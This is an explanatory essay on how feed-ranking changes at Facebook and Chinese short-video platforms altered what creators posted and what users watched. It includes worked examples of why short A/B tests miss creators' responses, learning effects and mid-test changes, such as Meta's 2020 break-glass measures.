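Mosseri expected Pages, the public profiles of companies, media outlets and politicians, to lose reach, video watch time and traffic to their websites. He expected the largest losses for Pages whose posts people rarely commented on, and smaller losses for Pages that started conversations. Anyone who ran a Page could read this as advice. He also said that live videos drew six times as many interactions as ordinary ones, and that Facebook would keep demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting.

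Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the change was meant to improve users' well-being, because research suggested that passively watching videos was worse for people than talking to each other. He expected time on Facebook to fall. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier*, a Wall Street Journal article that drew on internal documents, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using the site.

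The documents also described the points system that Facebook used to measure success. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before multipliers, a post with 300 likes scores 300. A post with 40 likes, 20 angry reactions and 10 significant comments scores 40 + 100 + 300 = 440, although far fewer people responded to it.

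The change worked by the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that time on the platform had fallen, as predicted, that the decline in comments had slowed, and that the number of daily users had mostly improved. But in surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

### How publishers and parties responded

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. He cited a BuzzFeed item called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If Facebook counted all the comments as significant, they were worth as many ranking points as 480,000 likes. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on animals and self-care did poorly. Peretti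 wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

Facebook's data scientists concluded that publishers and political parties were reorienting their posts towards outrage, and that the heavy weight on reshares amplified angry posts. In April 2019, two researchers reported on what European parties had told the company. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and blamed the algorithm. Spanish parties had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform.

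Staff proposed several fixes. One data scientist wanted to limit "deep reshares", where the viewer is neither a friend nor a follower of the person who first posted the item. Others focused on "downstream MSI", a part of the formula that ranked a post higher if people further down a chain of reshares seemed likely to comment on or share it. In early tests, reducing this component for posts on civic and health topics cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change in spring 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to testing it. According to her memo, he added that Facebook would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

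This condition matters because an ordinary A/B test does not measure whether publishers would stop producing sensational posts once they no longer benefited from them. It does show straight away that treated users comment less, and that they see less false content. The test may therefore record most of the downside of such a fix but only part of the benefit.

The Washington Post (2021) reported that in the same period Facebook cut the weight of an angry reaction in stages, from five points to zero by October 2020. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the Journal that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a team to limit the damage. In an October 2021 post to staff, which circulated as *Mark Zuckerberg's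 full response re FB whistleblower testimony*, Zuckerberg argued that a company putting profit first would not have made a change that it knew would reduce time on Facebook, and that advertisers do not want their ads next to angry content.

### Why a test on users misses the response

A hypothetical page posts once a day and can make either a calm post or a provocative one. The old policy shows a calm post to 100 of every 1,000 followers and a provocative one to 80. The new policy shows the calm post to 60 and the provocative one to 120. The page's owner cannot tell which followers are in a test and sees only the total reach. If a share p of followers is under the new policy, the calm post reaches 100 − 40p of every 1,000 followers and the provocative one reaches 80 + 40p, so the provocative post reaches more followers only when p is above 0.25.

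So during a test on 10% of users, the page keeps making calm posts, and users in both arms see them. Suppose that with calm posts, users spend 50 minutes a day under the old policy and 51 under the new one. Suppose also that provocative posts tire people, so with those they spend 47 minutes under the old policy and 49 under the new one. If every page behaves like this one, the results are as follows.

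| Share of users on the new policy | What pages make | Treatment average (minutes) | Control average (minutes) | Measured difference | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Calm posts | – | 50 | – | 50.0 |
| 10% | Calm posts | 51 | 50 | +1 | 50.1 |
| 50% | Provocative posts | 49 | 47 | +2 | 48.0 |
| 100% | Provocative posts | 49 | – | – | 49.0 |

The launch effect is 49 − 50 = −1, but every test gives a positive result. The larger test's estimate is further from the true effect because pages have already changed their posts, and the new posts hurt the control group more than the treatment group. A holdout after the launch would show the same +2, since its users see the provocative posts too.

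To see what the test leaves out, let Y(z, c) be the average outcome under policy z with content c, where c₀ is what creators make when everyone has the old policy and c₁ is what they make when everyone has the new one. Then

launch effect = Y(1, c₁) − Y(0, c₀) = [Y(1, c₀) − Y(0, c₀)] + [Y(1, c₁) − Y(1, c₀)].

The first bracket is what a small test measures, +1 in the example. The second is the effect of the creators' response on users who have the new policy, 49 − 51 = −2. A comparison between users who share one stock of content cannot measure this second effect.

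Real pages would switch at different points, and they would need time to notice the change. Peretti's email came about nine months after the announcement, so a rollout that took a few weeks could have finished before most publishers had adapted. The measured difference would then have stayed near +1 at every stage, with no sign of how publishers would later respond.

A platform could instead introduce the change country by country, as Google did with its boost for new videos. Parties write mainly for voters at home, so each party would face a single policy. The test would have to run for many months, and with only a handful of countries, its estimate would be imprecise. Two-sided isolation is a poor fit here because Facebook would have to hide each party's posts from half of its followers.

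### What else was happening in 2018

Facebook made the change everywhere, so nobody can observe what the Polish party would have posted in 2019 without it. The parties' explanations are useful because outsiders can't see how they decided what to post, but a party that campaigns nastily has a reason to blame an algorithm. Peretti also had a commercial interest in the formula.

Data on Polish posts only partly support this account. An analysis for The Washington Post found that a mix of positive and negative posts did well before 2018, but that negative posts became more likely to get many shares afterwards. However, one of the two main parties, Civic Platform, seems to have turned negative in 2015, when it lost elections. The other, Law and Justice, became more positive on its main page after 2018. Dominik Batorski, whose firm studied the posts, cautioned that much of the parties' fighting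 happens on pages they do not officially run. In Spain, insults and threats on public pages about politics rose by 43% over 15 months. The effect of the ranking change is hard to separate from other causes there, because the period began with clashes over Catalan independence in the autumn of 2017, before the change.

Anger can also spread without any change in what parties write. *Patterns of Negative Campaigning during the 2019 European Election*, a study of 8,153 party posts from twelve countries, found that parties published fewer negative posts than positive or neutral ones, but users shared the negative ones more. A user-randomised test could detect this kind of amplification, because the new policy selects more negative posts from the same stock. In the United States, *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* (Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah, 2022) found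 that shares of local Republican parties' posts doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties in the first half of 2019, although the Democrats posted more often. This happened only on Facebook, which suggests a cause specific to the platform rather than a general change in political mood. However, the jump came near the end of 2018, and the paper calls the algorithm only a possible cause.

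Publishers' traffic fell too. According to the measurement firm Comscore, from the second half of 2017 to the first half of 2018 visits fell by 13% at BuzzFeed, 46% at Breitbart and 53% at Topix, a site known for local forums. Facebook had also demoted engagement bait on 18 December 2017, six weeks before the MSI change took effect. In *Algorithms and Online News*, Chiou and Tucker (2025) used Comscore data to look for the cause of the fall in traffic. For 136 news sites, they compared visits from Facebook with visits from Twitter, which did not change its algorithm in those months. Visits from Facebook fell by 14% relative to Twitter after the December change, with the losses among the youngest quarter of sites. They found no measurable fall after the MSI change.

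This null result is weak evidence, because the estimated fall of 4% has a 95% interval from about −19% to +14%, and the data stop in March 2018 because Facebook changed the feed again in April. The 14% estimate is also uncertain. As a check, Chiou and Tucker compared November with October 2017, before either change, and found a fall of about 20%. That fall was not statistically significant, but it suggests that the gap between Facebook and Twitter varies a good deal from month to month. Their most relevant finding for creators' behaviour is that sites good at attracting visitors from search engines seemed to regain their Facebook traffic by January, while less skilled sites did not. The skilled sites may have replaced engagement bait with something that worked as well.

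For *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026), Zaman, Couto and Garimella asked 1,115 American users which Pages and groups they followed, and collected 193 million posts that a sample of those Pages and groups had published between 2012 and 2023. A statistical model fitted to data from before January 2018 estimated what would have happened without the change. The political share of posts was 15.5% above the estimate after one year and 22.1% above it after four, while the number of political posts barely differed from the estimate.

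Zaman and colleagues conclude that the ranking change filtered non-political posts out of people's feeds, but their data include everything the Pages and groups published, wherever it ranked, so ranking could not have removed posts from the data. If the estimates are right, Pages published fewer non-political posts. Politics averaged 18% of posts in their data, so a 15.5% rise in its share implies that non-political posts fell by about a sixth. That would be the kind of supply response that a user-randomised test cannot detect, though publishers may have cut back for reasons unrelated to the ranking change.

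The projection also assumes that a pattern from before 2018 would have continued through a pandemic and a presidential election. One of its inputs is the overall level of activity, which a ranking change could itself alter. For an earlier ranking change, in June 2016, the same method estimates an increase in the political share, but only from the third year onwards, when the 2018 change was already in force. The two estimates probably include some of the same posts.

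*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) lists how to separate an algorithm's effect from changes in the supply of news as an open question. There is strong evidence that Facebook's 2018 formula rewarded comments and reshares, and fairly good evidence that some publishers and parties adapted to it. It is unknown how much of the angrier tone on Facebook came from their adaptation.

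### Experiments on what makes people post

Random assignment can answer the narrower question of whether the videos people watch affect how much they produce themselves. In *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment on a video platform with more than 380 million daily users. The platform randomly chose 15% of the most popular 0.3% of creators. For eight days in January 2021, it left these creators out of the recommendations of a tenth of its users and compared those users with another tenth whose recommendations did not change.

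The analysis covered about 100,000 people who had both watched and uploaded videos in the previous month. Users like these supply roughly 90% of the platform's videos. The typical creator shown to the treatment group was 26% less popular than the typical creator shown to the control group. People in the treatment group watched 1.34% less and uploaded 2.71% more videos. Over the next two years, their uploads drew as many likes, comments and shares per video as the control group's.

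Zeng and colleagues offer two explanations. People who watch less have more time to film, and people who see less famous creators may think their own chances are better. The experiment can't separate these, because nothing in it changed one without the other. They nevertheless built a model in which a user divides the day between watching, filming and other leisure. The satisfaction from each extra upload is

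b₀ + b₁ × (popularity of recommended creators / user's own popularity),

and the estimated b₁ is negative, so seeing stars discourages people who have few followers. For several groups of users, the model favours recommending less popular creators than the platform did.

A launch could differ from this test in at least three ways. Both groups could watch the extra videos, so the 1.34% loss of viewing leaves out any benefit from a larger supply. The hidden stars stopped being recommended to only a tenth of users, and they might post less or leave if they were no longer recommended to anyone. The newly encouraged creators would also compete with one another for viewers' attention, which could discourage some of them again.

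The video company Kuaishou wants to know which particular videos prompt people to post. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ALM-MTA*, define a video's credit as the drop in a user's chance of uploading if that one video disappeared from the sequence the user had watched. In symbols, with T for the sequence, τ for the video and X for what the platform knows about the user,

credit = P(upload | do(T), X) − P(upload | do(T without τ), X).

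The notation "do" means that the sequence is set by intervention, not just observed. Someone who already plans to film a dance tends to watch dance videos first, so observation alone would make those videos appear to cause an upload that would have happened anyway.

The team accounts for such hidden causes with the front-door method, which traces an effect through an intermediate step. Suppose half of a platform's users watch a certain dance video, and 30% of those viewers open the editing tool with the same song, compared with 10% of the other users. Upload rates are as follows.

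| | Opened the tool | Did not open it |
|---|---|---|
| Watched the video | 50% | 10% |
| Did not watch | 30% | 2% |

Watchers upload 22% of the time and non-watchers 4.8%, a gap of 17.2 points. The front-door method first estimates the effect of opening the tool, averaging over watchers and non-watchers so that a prior interest in dancing does not bias the estimate. The upload rate is (50 + 30)/2 = 40% with the tool and (10 + 2)/2 = 6% without it, a difference of 34 points. Watching raises the chance of opening the tool by 20 points, so the estimated effect of the video on uploads is 0.20 × 34 = 6.8 points, about 40% of the raw gap.

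The method works only if the video's whole effect passes through the intermediate step and no hidden cause affects that step. The second condition is doubtful here, since a person in the mood to film is more likely to open the editing tool whatever they have just watched. Kuaishou also cannot observe the step directly, so the team trains a neural network to infer it by comparing each upload with the videos the user had seen. They train a second network to keep the first network's output from revealing whether the user uploaded. They report that the system raised the number of daily active creators by 0.6% and daily users by 0.04%, or about 160,000 people on a platform with 400 million daily users. These gains show that the credits are useful for choosing what to recommend, but a recommender could achieve them even if the individual credits were fairly inaccurate.

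Both projects study creators as viewers. Neither changed how the platform ranked people's own videos, which is what Facebook did to publishers in 2018.

### When tastes and content move together

Facebook's documents describe creators moving towards whatever the ranking rewards. Users' tastes may also shift towards what they are shown. Lin, Jin and colleagues model both changes in *User-Creator Feature Dynamics in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* and prove that such a system polarises and loses diversity. Common methods of adding diversity to recommendations fail to prevent this, but showing each user only the few most relevant items, known as top-k recommendation, can.

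A simpler example than theirs shows how adding variety to each feed can reduce it overall. Two equally large groups of users have tastes at 2 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and two creators make content at 3 and 7. In each round, users move a tenth of the way towards the average of what they see, and creators move a tenth of the way towards the average taste of their audience. If the recommender shows each group only the nearer creator, users and creators meet at 2.5 and 7.5 and stay there. If it takes one post in five from the other creator, then after 50 rounds everyone is at about 4.7 or 5.3, and the two creators make almost the same thing. (This version is too simple to produce opposing camps, so it illustrates the loss of diversity and not the polarisation.)

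A short A/B test of the mixed feed would measure a positive effect on variety, because in the first rounds treatment users would see posts from both 3 and 7 while control users saw only one kind. The creators would converge only after the launch.

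## When the recommender learns from the intervention: a sleep-reminder campaign

A recommender trains on people's reactions, so an intervention can keep affecting feeds after it ends. Luo and colleagues looked for this effect in a campaign that asked users of a Chinese short-video app to go to bed.

### One boosted clip

In spring 2022 the platform recruited 28 celebrities, mostly actors and singers, to record clips of about 30 seconds or less. In them, the celebrities told viewers, as a friend might, that it was late and time to sleep. The platform presented the campaign as a way to support users' well-being, and also used it to study how a small change in ranking affects people and the system.

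From 29 April to 6 May, it assigned 10% of its users at random to the treatment and 90% to the control. Control users got the ordinary score, f(user, video, context), where the context includes the time of day. For treated users, the score of each reminder clip became

score = f(user, video, context) + b × 1{treated user, between 1 and 5 a.m., no reminder served yet}.

The term in braces equals 1 when all three conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The platform has not disclosed b. A boosted clip still had to outscore other videos to appear in the feed. The boost switched off for a user once a reminder had appeared in their feed, so nobody received more than one boosted clip. Users received about 400 recommendations a day, so this was at most one video in roughly 3,200 over the eight days. Luo and colleagues then drew a random sample of 200,000 users who were active on the first day, half from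 each group.

### More late-night use, not less

The campaign raised late-night use (time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m.) instead of lowering it.

| Outcome in the campaign week | Average over everyone assigned | Estimate for those the boost reached |
|---|---|---|
| Late-night use | +14.75% | +93% |
| Total use | +2.18% | +13.5% |
| Short-video viewing | +2.71% | +16.8% |
| Live-stream viewing | No significant effect | No significant effect |

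The figures of 14.75% and 2.18% are averages over everyone in the treatment group, whether or not they saw a reminder. Only 18.48% of them saw one, as did 2.26% of control users, because a clip could sometimes rank high enough without the boost. The boost therefore showed a reminder to an extra 16.22% of users. If assignment affected people only by showing them a clip, those extra users account for the whole difference between the groups, and the effect on them is the average effect divided by 0.1622. For late-night use, that is 0.0574 / 0.1622 = 0.354 standard deviations.

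The 93% probably overstates the proportional rise, because it compares this gain with average late-night use across the whole sample. That average includes the 34% or so who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. that week, whom the boost could not reach. If the people it did reach resembled the other late-night users, their normal late-night use was about 1.5 times the sample average, and the rise was closer to 60%.

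That is still a very large effect for one clip. Taking the platform's typical use of about 1.8 hours a day per user as the baseline, total use rises by 2.4 minutes a day averaged over everyone assigned, and by about 15 minutes a day averaged over those reached. The second figure covers all eight days, including any before the person saw the clip.

The daily analysis overstates the precision of these estimates because it treats 1.6 million user-days as independent, although each user contributes eight of them. A weekly analysis that counts each user once gives 95% intervals of about 12% to 16% for late-night use and 1.2% to 2.9% for total use. It also covers the eight weeks after the boost ended.

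| Week | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +13.82% | +2.07% |
| 1 week after | +6.93% | +0.86% |
| 2 weeks after | +6.14% | +0.80% |
| 4 weeks after | +4.95% | +0.94% |
| 6 weeks after | +4.80% | +0.85% |
| 8 weeks after | +3.60% | No significant effect |

The lasting rise in late-night use is well established, but the one in total use is borderline, since its 95% interval includes zero in weeks 1, 2 and 6 and in the last two weeks.

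Among people who had not used the app at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use was about 2% lower in the treatment group. This is the intended direction, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

### How a bedtime reminder could retrain a feed

Luo and colleagues explain the result as forced exploration, which works in five steps.

1. The recommender underestimates a user's interest in celebrity videos and shows few of them. The user has little chance to react to such videos, so the logs contain little that would correct the estimate.
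2. The ordinary signals are too weak to justify a change of policy. Luo and colleagues call this range of weak signals an inaction zone.
3. The boost puts a celebrity clip in the feed that the old policy would have left out.
4. The user watches it, which gives the recommender information it would not otherwise have had.
5. The recommender updates its picture of the user and shows more celebrity videos and related material. The boost has ended by then, but the new policy remains.

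Platforms usually explore on purpose and try to limit the engagement they lose by doing so, as *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) describes. The sleep-reminder campaign had a different aim, but it may have caused exploration by accident.

The paper's formal model can be put into numbers. Suppose a user's ideal feed would be 30% celebrity content, but the system's estimate is 10%. After new data, the estimate becomes

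(1 − ω) × 10% + ω × 30%,

where ω lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the data are more informative. Suppose also that the platform changes the feed only if the estimate moves by more than 5 points. Ordinary viewing, with ω = 0.1, moves the estimate to 12%, and the feed stays as it was. Data from the campaign, with ω = 0.4, move it to 18%, and the feed changes. The model scores the match between feed and taste as 1 minus the squared gap between them, so the match improves from 0.960 to 0.986, and the user watches more.

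The inaction zone is the least realistic part of this model. A recommender that retrains every few days can add up small signals, and three rounds of ordinary data would move the estimate past the 5-point threshold if the system kept that data. The model also requires the reaction to one clip to be much more informative than ordinary viewing, which Luo and colleagues assume but do not measure. Their model therefore shows how a short campaign could have a lasting effect, but not why the effect was so large.

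### What changed in the feeds

If the recommender updated its policy, people's feeds should look different afterwards. Luo and colleagues compared the shares of 38 content categories in the two groups' recommendations.

| Category | Share of control users' feeds | Relative change, campaign week | Relative change, next eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 3.92% | +3.85% | +3.89% |
| Anime | 3.19% | +2.19% | +2.45% |
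| Celebrity entertainment | 2.03% | +1.46% | +0.58% |
| Sports | 1.83% | +1.20% | +1.34% |
| Cars | 2.33% | −1.47% | −1.79% |
| Current affairs | 0.61% | −1.83% | −1.29% |
| Books | 1.26% | −2.42% | −2.41% |

The changes are small in absolute terms. Games gained the most, rising from 3.92% to 4.07% of the average feed. For the users the boost reached, the implied gain is just under one percentage point.

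Luo and colleagues also found that the more often a category had appeared in celebrity fans' feeds before the campaign, the more it gained (p < 0.001). They interpret this as a sign that the system had revised its estimate of what people like.

Oddly, though, celebrity videos gained less than games or anime, and most of their gain disappeared after the campaign. Two other explanations could account for part of the pattern. The first is the time of day, which the ranking takes into account. People who stay up later may see more of whatever the system shows at 2 a.m., even if its estimate of their interests has not changed. But the effect on late-night use halved after the campaign, while the gain for games did not shrink at all, which counts against this explanation.

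The other is chance. People's taste for games tends to last, so if the treatment group happened to contain slightly more people who like games, the two groups' feeds would differ by a constant amount every week, much as the table shows. Before the campaign the groups were alike in demographics and time spent, but Luo and colleagues do not report whether the groups watched similar kinds of videos. They did examine the first video of each session on the first day, where reminders almost never appeared, and found no systematic difference. This is some reassurance, but one slot on one day contains far less data than nine weeks of whole feeds. Comparing the two groups' feeds in the week before the campaign would be a better check.

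The treatment also made people more likely to play recommended videos. Control users played 27.18% of the celebrity videos in their feeds, and the treatment raised this conversion rate by a relative 1.18% in the campaign week and 0.84% afterwards. Rates rose in almost every category, and the increases had no clear relationship to the celebrity score (p = 0.23). Luo and colleagues infer that the system also got better at choosing videos within each category.

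Luo and colleagues' account also predicts that the effect varies with how certain the system's estimates of users' preferences already were. They sorted users into five equal groups by the share of celebrity videos in their feeds before the campaign. During the campaign, that share fell by 0.05% in the group where it had been largest and rose by 1.13%, 1.71%, 0.62% and 0.62% in the next four groups. They argue that the estimates were already certain for users at both ends, so the system had most to learn about those in the middle.

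This is the weakest evidence in the paper, because none of the differences from the first group is statistically significant. A peak in the bottom group would also have fitted the theory at least as well, since people whose feeds contain hardly any celebrity videos are obvious candidates for under-supply.

### Did the system learn, or did people like the celebrities?

A simpler explanation is that people enjoyed seeing a star address them at 2 a.m. and stayed to watch more. Luo and colleagues argue that enjoyment of a novelty should fade when the clips stop and should not change how often the system recommends anime. They take more seriously the possibility that the clips worked like advertisements, which can have lasting effects and raise interest in related products. But in that case, conversion rates should have risen most for categories close to celebrity entertainment, and they rose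 broadly instead.

That test does not rule out the possibility that users came to like the app more in general. Luo and colleagues argue against this explanation by pointing out that live-stream viewing, which the boosted ranking does not control, did not change. But the weekly estimate for live streams has a 95% interval of about −2% to +3%, which includes the 2.07% rise in total use, so live viewing could have risen as much as total use without the experiment detecting it.

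Habit is harder to dismiss, because someone who stays up until 2 a.m. for a week may keep doing so whatever the recommender has learnt. Luo and colleagues argue that habit would repeat old viewing patterns rather than reshape the feed, so their case against it depends on the category evidence. They report late-night and total use but not daytime use. Daytime use would be informative because a feed that better matches a person's tastes should also hold their attention at noon.

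Automated accounts let researchers study the system's learning separately from changes in the user, because a program has no moods or habits. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) created TikTok accounts and copied their viewing histories to new ones by replaying the app's network traffic. Because the copies started with identical histories, differences in how the researchers made them behave could explain later differences between their feeds. In one trial, the original account had watched cooking videos. Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching it, 16% for copies that skipped it, and 4.75% for copies that marked it "Not Interested". The feed can therefore change a great deal even when the user's tastes are held fixed.

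How long such learning lasts depends on what the account does next. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, gave bot accounts the histories of real viewers of far-right videos, then switched them to moderate ones. Far-right videos largely disappeared from YouTube's sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage 90 videos after the switch. For TikTok, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?* (2025) reported a Washington Post analysis of 14.8 million videos shown to nearly 900 Americans. On average, it took 1.3 skips to cancel the effect of watching a full video about cats or politics, and 2.2 skips for one about mental health. TikTok disputes the method.

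By these standards, the signal from a single reminder should have faded within days, since people on the Chinese app see 400 videos a day and skip most of them. For the effect to last eight weeks, people had to keep watching what the altered feed offered, which renewed the signal each day. Either the system had found a taste people already had, or the clips had changed what they wanted to do at night.

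The platform could tell these explanations apart by adding a third group that sees the same clips under the same boost, while leaving that group's reactions to the clips out of the training data. If their late-night use rose during the campaign and then fell back to the control group's level, the lasting effect in the original treatment group would come from the model. If their use stayed high, the effect would come from a change in the users. A fourth group, which saw the same celebrities talking about something else, would show whether the bedtime message mattered.

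Without such groups, the evidence that the system learned is suggestive. The experiment establishes that the clips caused a lasting rise in late-night use, because the platform assigned the boost at random. But the evidence that the model's learning explains this rise comes from the pattern across categories, which could be due to chance differences between the groups.

### What a one-week test would have concluded

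A test that ended with the campaign would have correctly found that late-night use rose, by about 14%. It would have missed that use was still nearly 7% higher a week later. The platform could have concluded that the reminders failed as a nudge and dropped them, wrongly expecting late-night use to return to normal. Based on the weekly figures, roughly three quarters of the extra late-night use over the nine weeks came after the boost had ended.

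A team that wanted more engagement could also have misread the test by taking the 2.18% as the gain from each week of a permanent campaign. If forced exploration is the right explanation, most of the benefit comes from the first few reactions, and the system would learn little from a second campaign with the same celebrities. If people simply enjoyed the clips, a second campaign might work about as well as the first. One week of data cannot distinguish these cases, which imply different decisions.

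If the platform had instead run the boost in odd weeks and the old policy in even weeks, about half of the boost's effect on late-night use would have persisted into the even weeks. Comparing the two sets of weeks would have made the boost look about half as strong as it was.

Luo and colleagues recommend that platforms judge campaigns over longer periods and count their effect on the model. They also suggest that platforms could design campaigns as exploration, to find tastes the recommender has missed. They acknowledge a tension with the campaign's original purpose, because the same mechanism that improves recommendations kept people up later. They did not measure sleep or well-being, so any harm to users is unknown.

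### Why interference probably shrinks the estimates

One recommender was trained on data from both groups, as in Si's framework. If treated users' reactions raised the scores of celebrity videos for everyone, the gap between the groups narrowed, so Luo and colleagues regard their estimates as lower bounds. Zheng and Zhao expect most small tests to underestimate effects too.

Luo and colleagues think the leak was small because treated users made up only 10% of the platform, the boost changed a tiny part of their feeds, the models update in batches, and each person's recommendations depend mainly on that person's own history. But if one clip in thousands is too little to influence the shared model, it is surprising that it changed the treated users' own feeds for weeks. Both can be true only if the learning happened almost entirely in the system's separate profile of each user, where a single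 reaction counts for far more than it does in data pooled from 400 million people.

The lower bound also assumes that any spillover to the control group made its feeds more engaging. But a shift towards games might suit people awake at 2 a.m. and bore everyone else. Control users would then have watched slightly less because of the campaign, and the measured difference would be too large.

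## When the control feed changes mid-test: Meta's 2020 election experiment

In the sleep-reminder campaign, the control group's feeds could change only through what the recommender had learnt from other people. Engineers can also change a control group's feeds directly by releasing new versions while a test runs. The best-documented example comes from an experiment that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ran with university researchers around the US presidential election of 3 November 2020.

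### Three months on a chronological feed

Critics of ranked feeds often propose a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested this change in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, they gave a random group of consenting users a chronological feed, while the control group kept Meta's ranking. Meta recruited the participants, all adults in the United States, with survey invitations at the top of their feeds.

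The team measured how long people spent on the platforms, how often they liked, commented and shared, and what kinds of content they saw. Surveys covered political knowledge, participation, issue polarisation (how far apart people are on issues) and affective polarisation (how much they dislike supporters of the other party). *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises the results, and those for Facebook are below.

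| Outcome on Facebook | Chronological feed compared with ranked feed |
|---|---|
| Time spent and activity | Substantially lower |
| Share of content from untrustworthy sources | More than two-thirds higher |
| Share of uncivil content | Almost half lower |
| Share of content from politically like-minded sources | 48.1% against 53.7% |
| Share of content from sources on the other side | 18.7% against 20.7% |
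| Polarisation, political knowledge, participation | No significant difference |

The dispute concerns the second row. The ranked feed held 40.9% fewer untrustworthy posts than a chronological feed of the same length. A reader could naturally conclude that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from falsehoods, and that switching it off would expose them to more.

### Sixty-three emergency changes

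Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the control group had not been using Facebook's normal ranking. During the experiment, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to slow false claims of voter fraud after the election. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes.

To estimate how much these changes mattered, Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset that counts views of links to news articles. They classified more than a thousand news outlets as trustworthy or untrustworthy using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, untrustworthy outlets' share of all news views was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. They infer that the emergency changes may account for a considerable part of the 40.9% gap. In another abstract of their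 article, they state more firmly that the measures "systematically reduced" misinformation, but a fall over time does not establish that the measures caused it.

Few details of the measures are public. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, compiled a timeline from press reports, a book and a leaked memo by staff of the congressional committee that investigated the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Their team, which includes Guess and many of the same researchers, asked Meta for more information. Meta declined, on the grounds that publicity could make the measures less effective in future. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, points out that the committee received the full list but that the memo, which he helped to write, describes only 12 of the 63. The timeline includes these:

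| Emergency measure | In force | Direct effect on a chronological feed? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop recommending groups less than 21 days old | From 4 October, never withdrawn | Yes |
| Slow the spread of links to unfamiliar websites | 9 October to 1 or 10 December | Probably not |
| Limit each user to 100 group invitations | 15 October to about 3 December | Yes |
| Freeze comments on posts in groups with many hateful comments | 21 October to 1 December | Yes |
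| Demote posts with keywords about voter fraud | 5 to 30 November | Probably not |
| Demote users who repeatedly posted debunked claims | 5 November to 3 December | Probably not |
| Demote low-quality news outlets and boost high-quality ones | 7 November to 10 December | Probably not |

The last column is an inference from how the measures worked. A demotion lowers a post's position in a ranking, so it should have little direct effect on a feed sorted by time. But if limits on groups lead fewer people to join a group, fewer people see its posts, whatever the order of their feeds.

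Some changes were accidental. On 8 December a Facebook employee noted that the company had mistakenly switched off three measures too early, and the company chose not to restore them. A system for restricting high-profile posts that broke the rules stopped working in early November and let through 3,100 highly viral posts before engineers noticed the error in mid-January.

### How much of the gap remains

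The control group's ranked feed had 59.1 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency measures cut the ranked feed's untrustworthy content by 24%, it would have had roughly 59.1 / 0.76 = 78 without them, so the gap would have been about 22% instead of 41%.

This assumes that the drop lasted throughout the test and that the measures left the chronological feed untouched. To relax both assumptions, let c be the average cut in the ranked feed over the whole test and d the average cut in the chronological feed. Then

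gap without the measures = 1 − 0.591 × (1 − d) / (1 − c).

| Assumption | c | d | Gap without the measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full effect for all 91 days, ranked feed only | 24% | 0% | 22% |
| Full effect from 3 November only, ranked feed only | 13% | 0% | 32% |
| Full effect for all 91 days, smaller effect on the chronological feed | 24% | 10% | 30% |
| Same effect on both feeds | 24% | 24% | 41% |
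| Twice the effect for all 91 days, ranked feed only | 48% | 0% | Ranked feed 14% worse |

Bagchi's drop begins on 3 November, with only 51 of the test's 91 days left. But several of Meta's measures began in October, so Bagchi's "before" period already included some of them, and the 24% drop may understate the measures' combined effect. Meta withdrew many others between 30 November and 10 December, two weeks or more before the test ended. González-Bailón and colleagues found that views of posts that fact-checkers had rated false fell from about 50 million a day in July to nearly zero just before the election, and rose again as Meta withdrew the measures. Most of that fall came before the first known measure, which suggests that Facebook made other changes that nobody outside the company has documented.

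The emergency measures may also have changed the chronological feed, both through the limits on groups and through what friends shared. Participants with a chronological feed still saw posts their friends had shared, and nearly all of those friends had ranked feeds. If the measures hid a false story from the friends, the friends couldn't pass it on.

The 24% and the 40.9% also have different denominators. Bagchi and colleagues measured untrustworthy outlets' share of news views, whereas Guess and colleagues measured untrustworthy sources' share of everything people saw. Suppose 10 of every 100 news views go to untrustworthy outlets. If a boost for high-quality news raised the other 90 views to 122, the untrustworthy share would fall from 10% to 7.6%, a drop of 24%, although people saw as much untrustworthy news as before. The untrustworthy share of the whole feed would barely change, because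 news is a small part of it. Average views of low-quality news did fall, so the boost could explain only part of the 24%.

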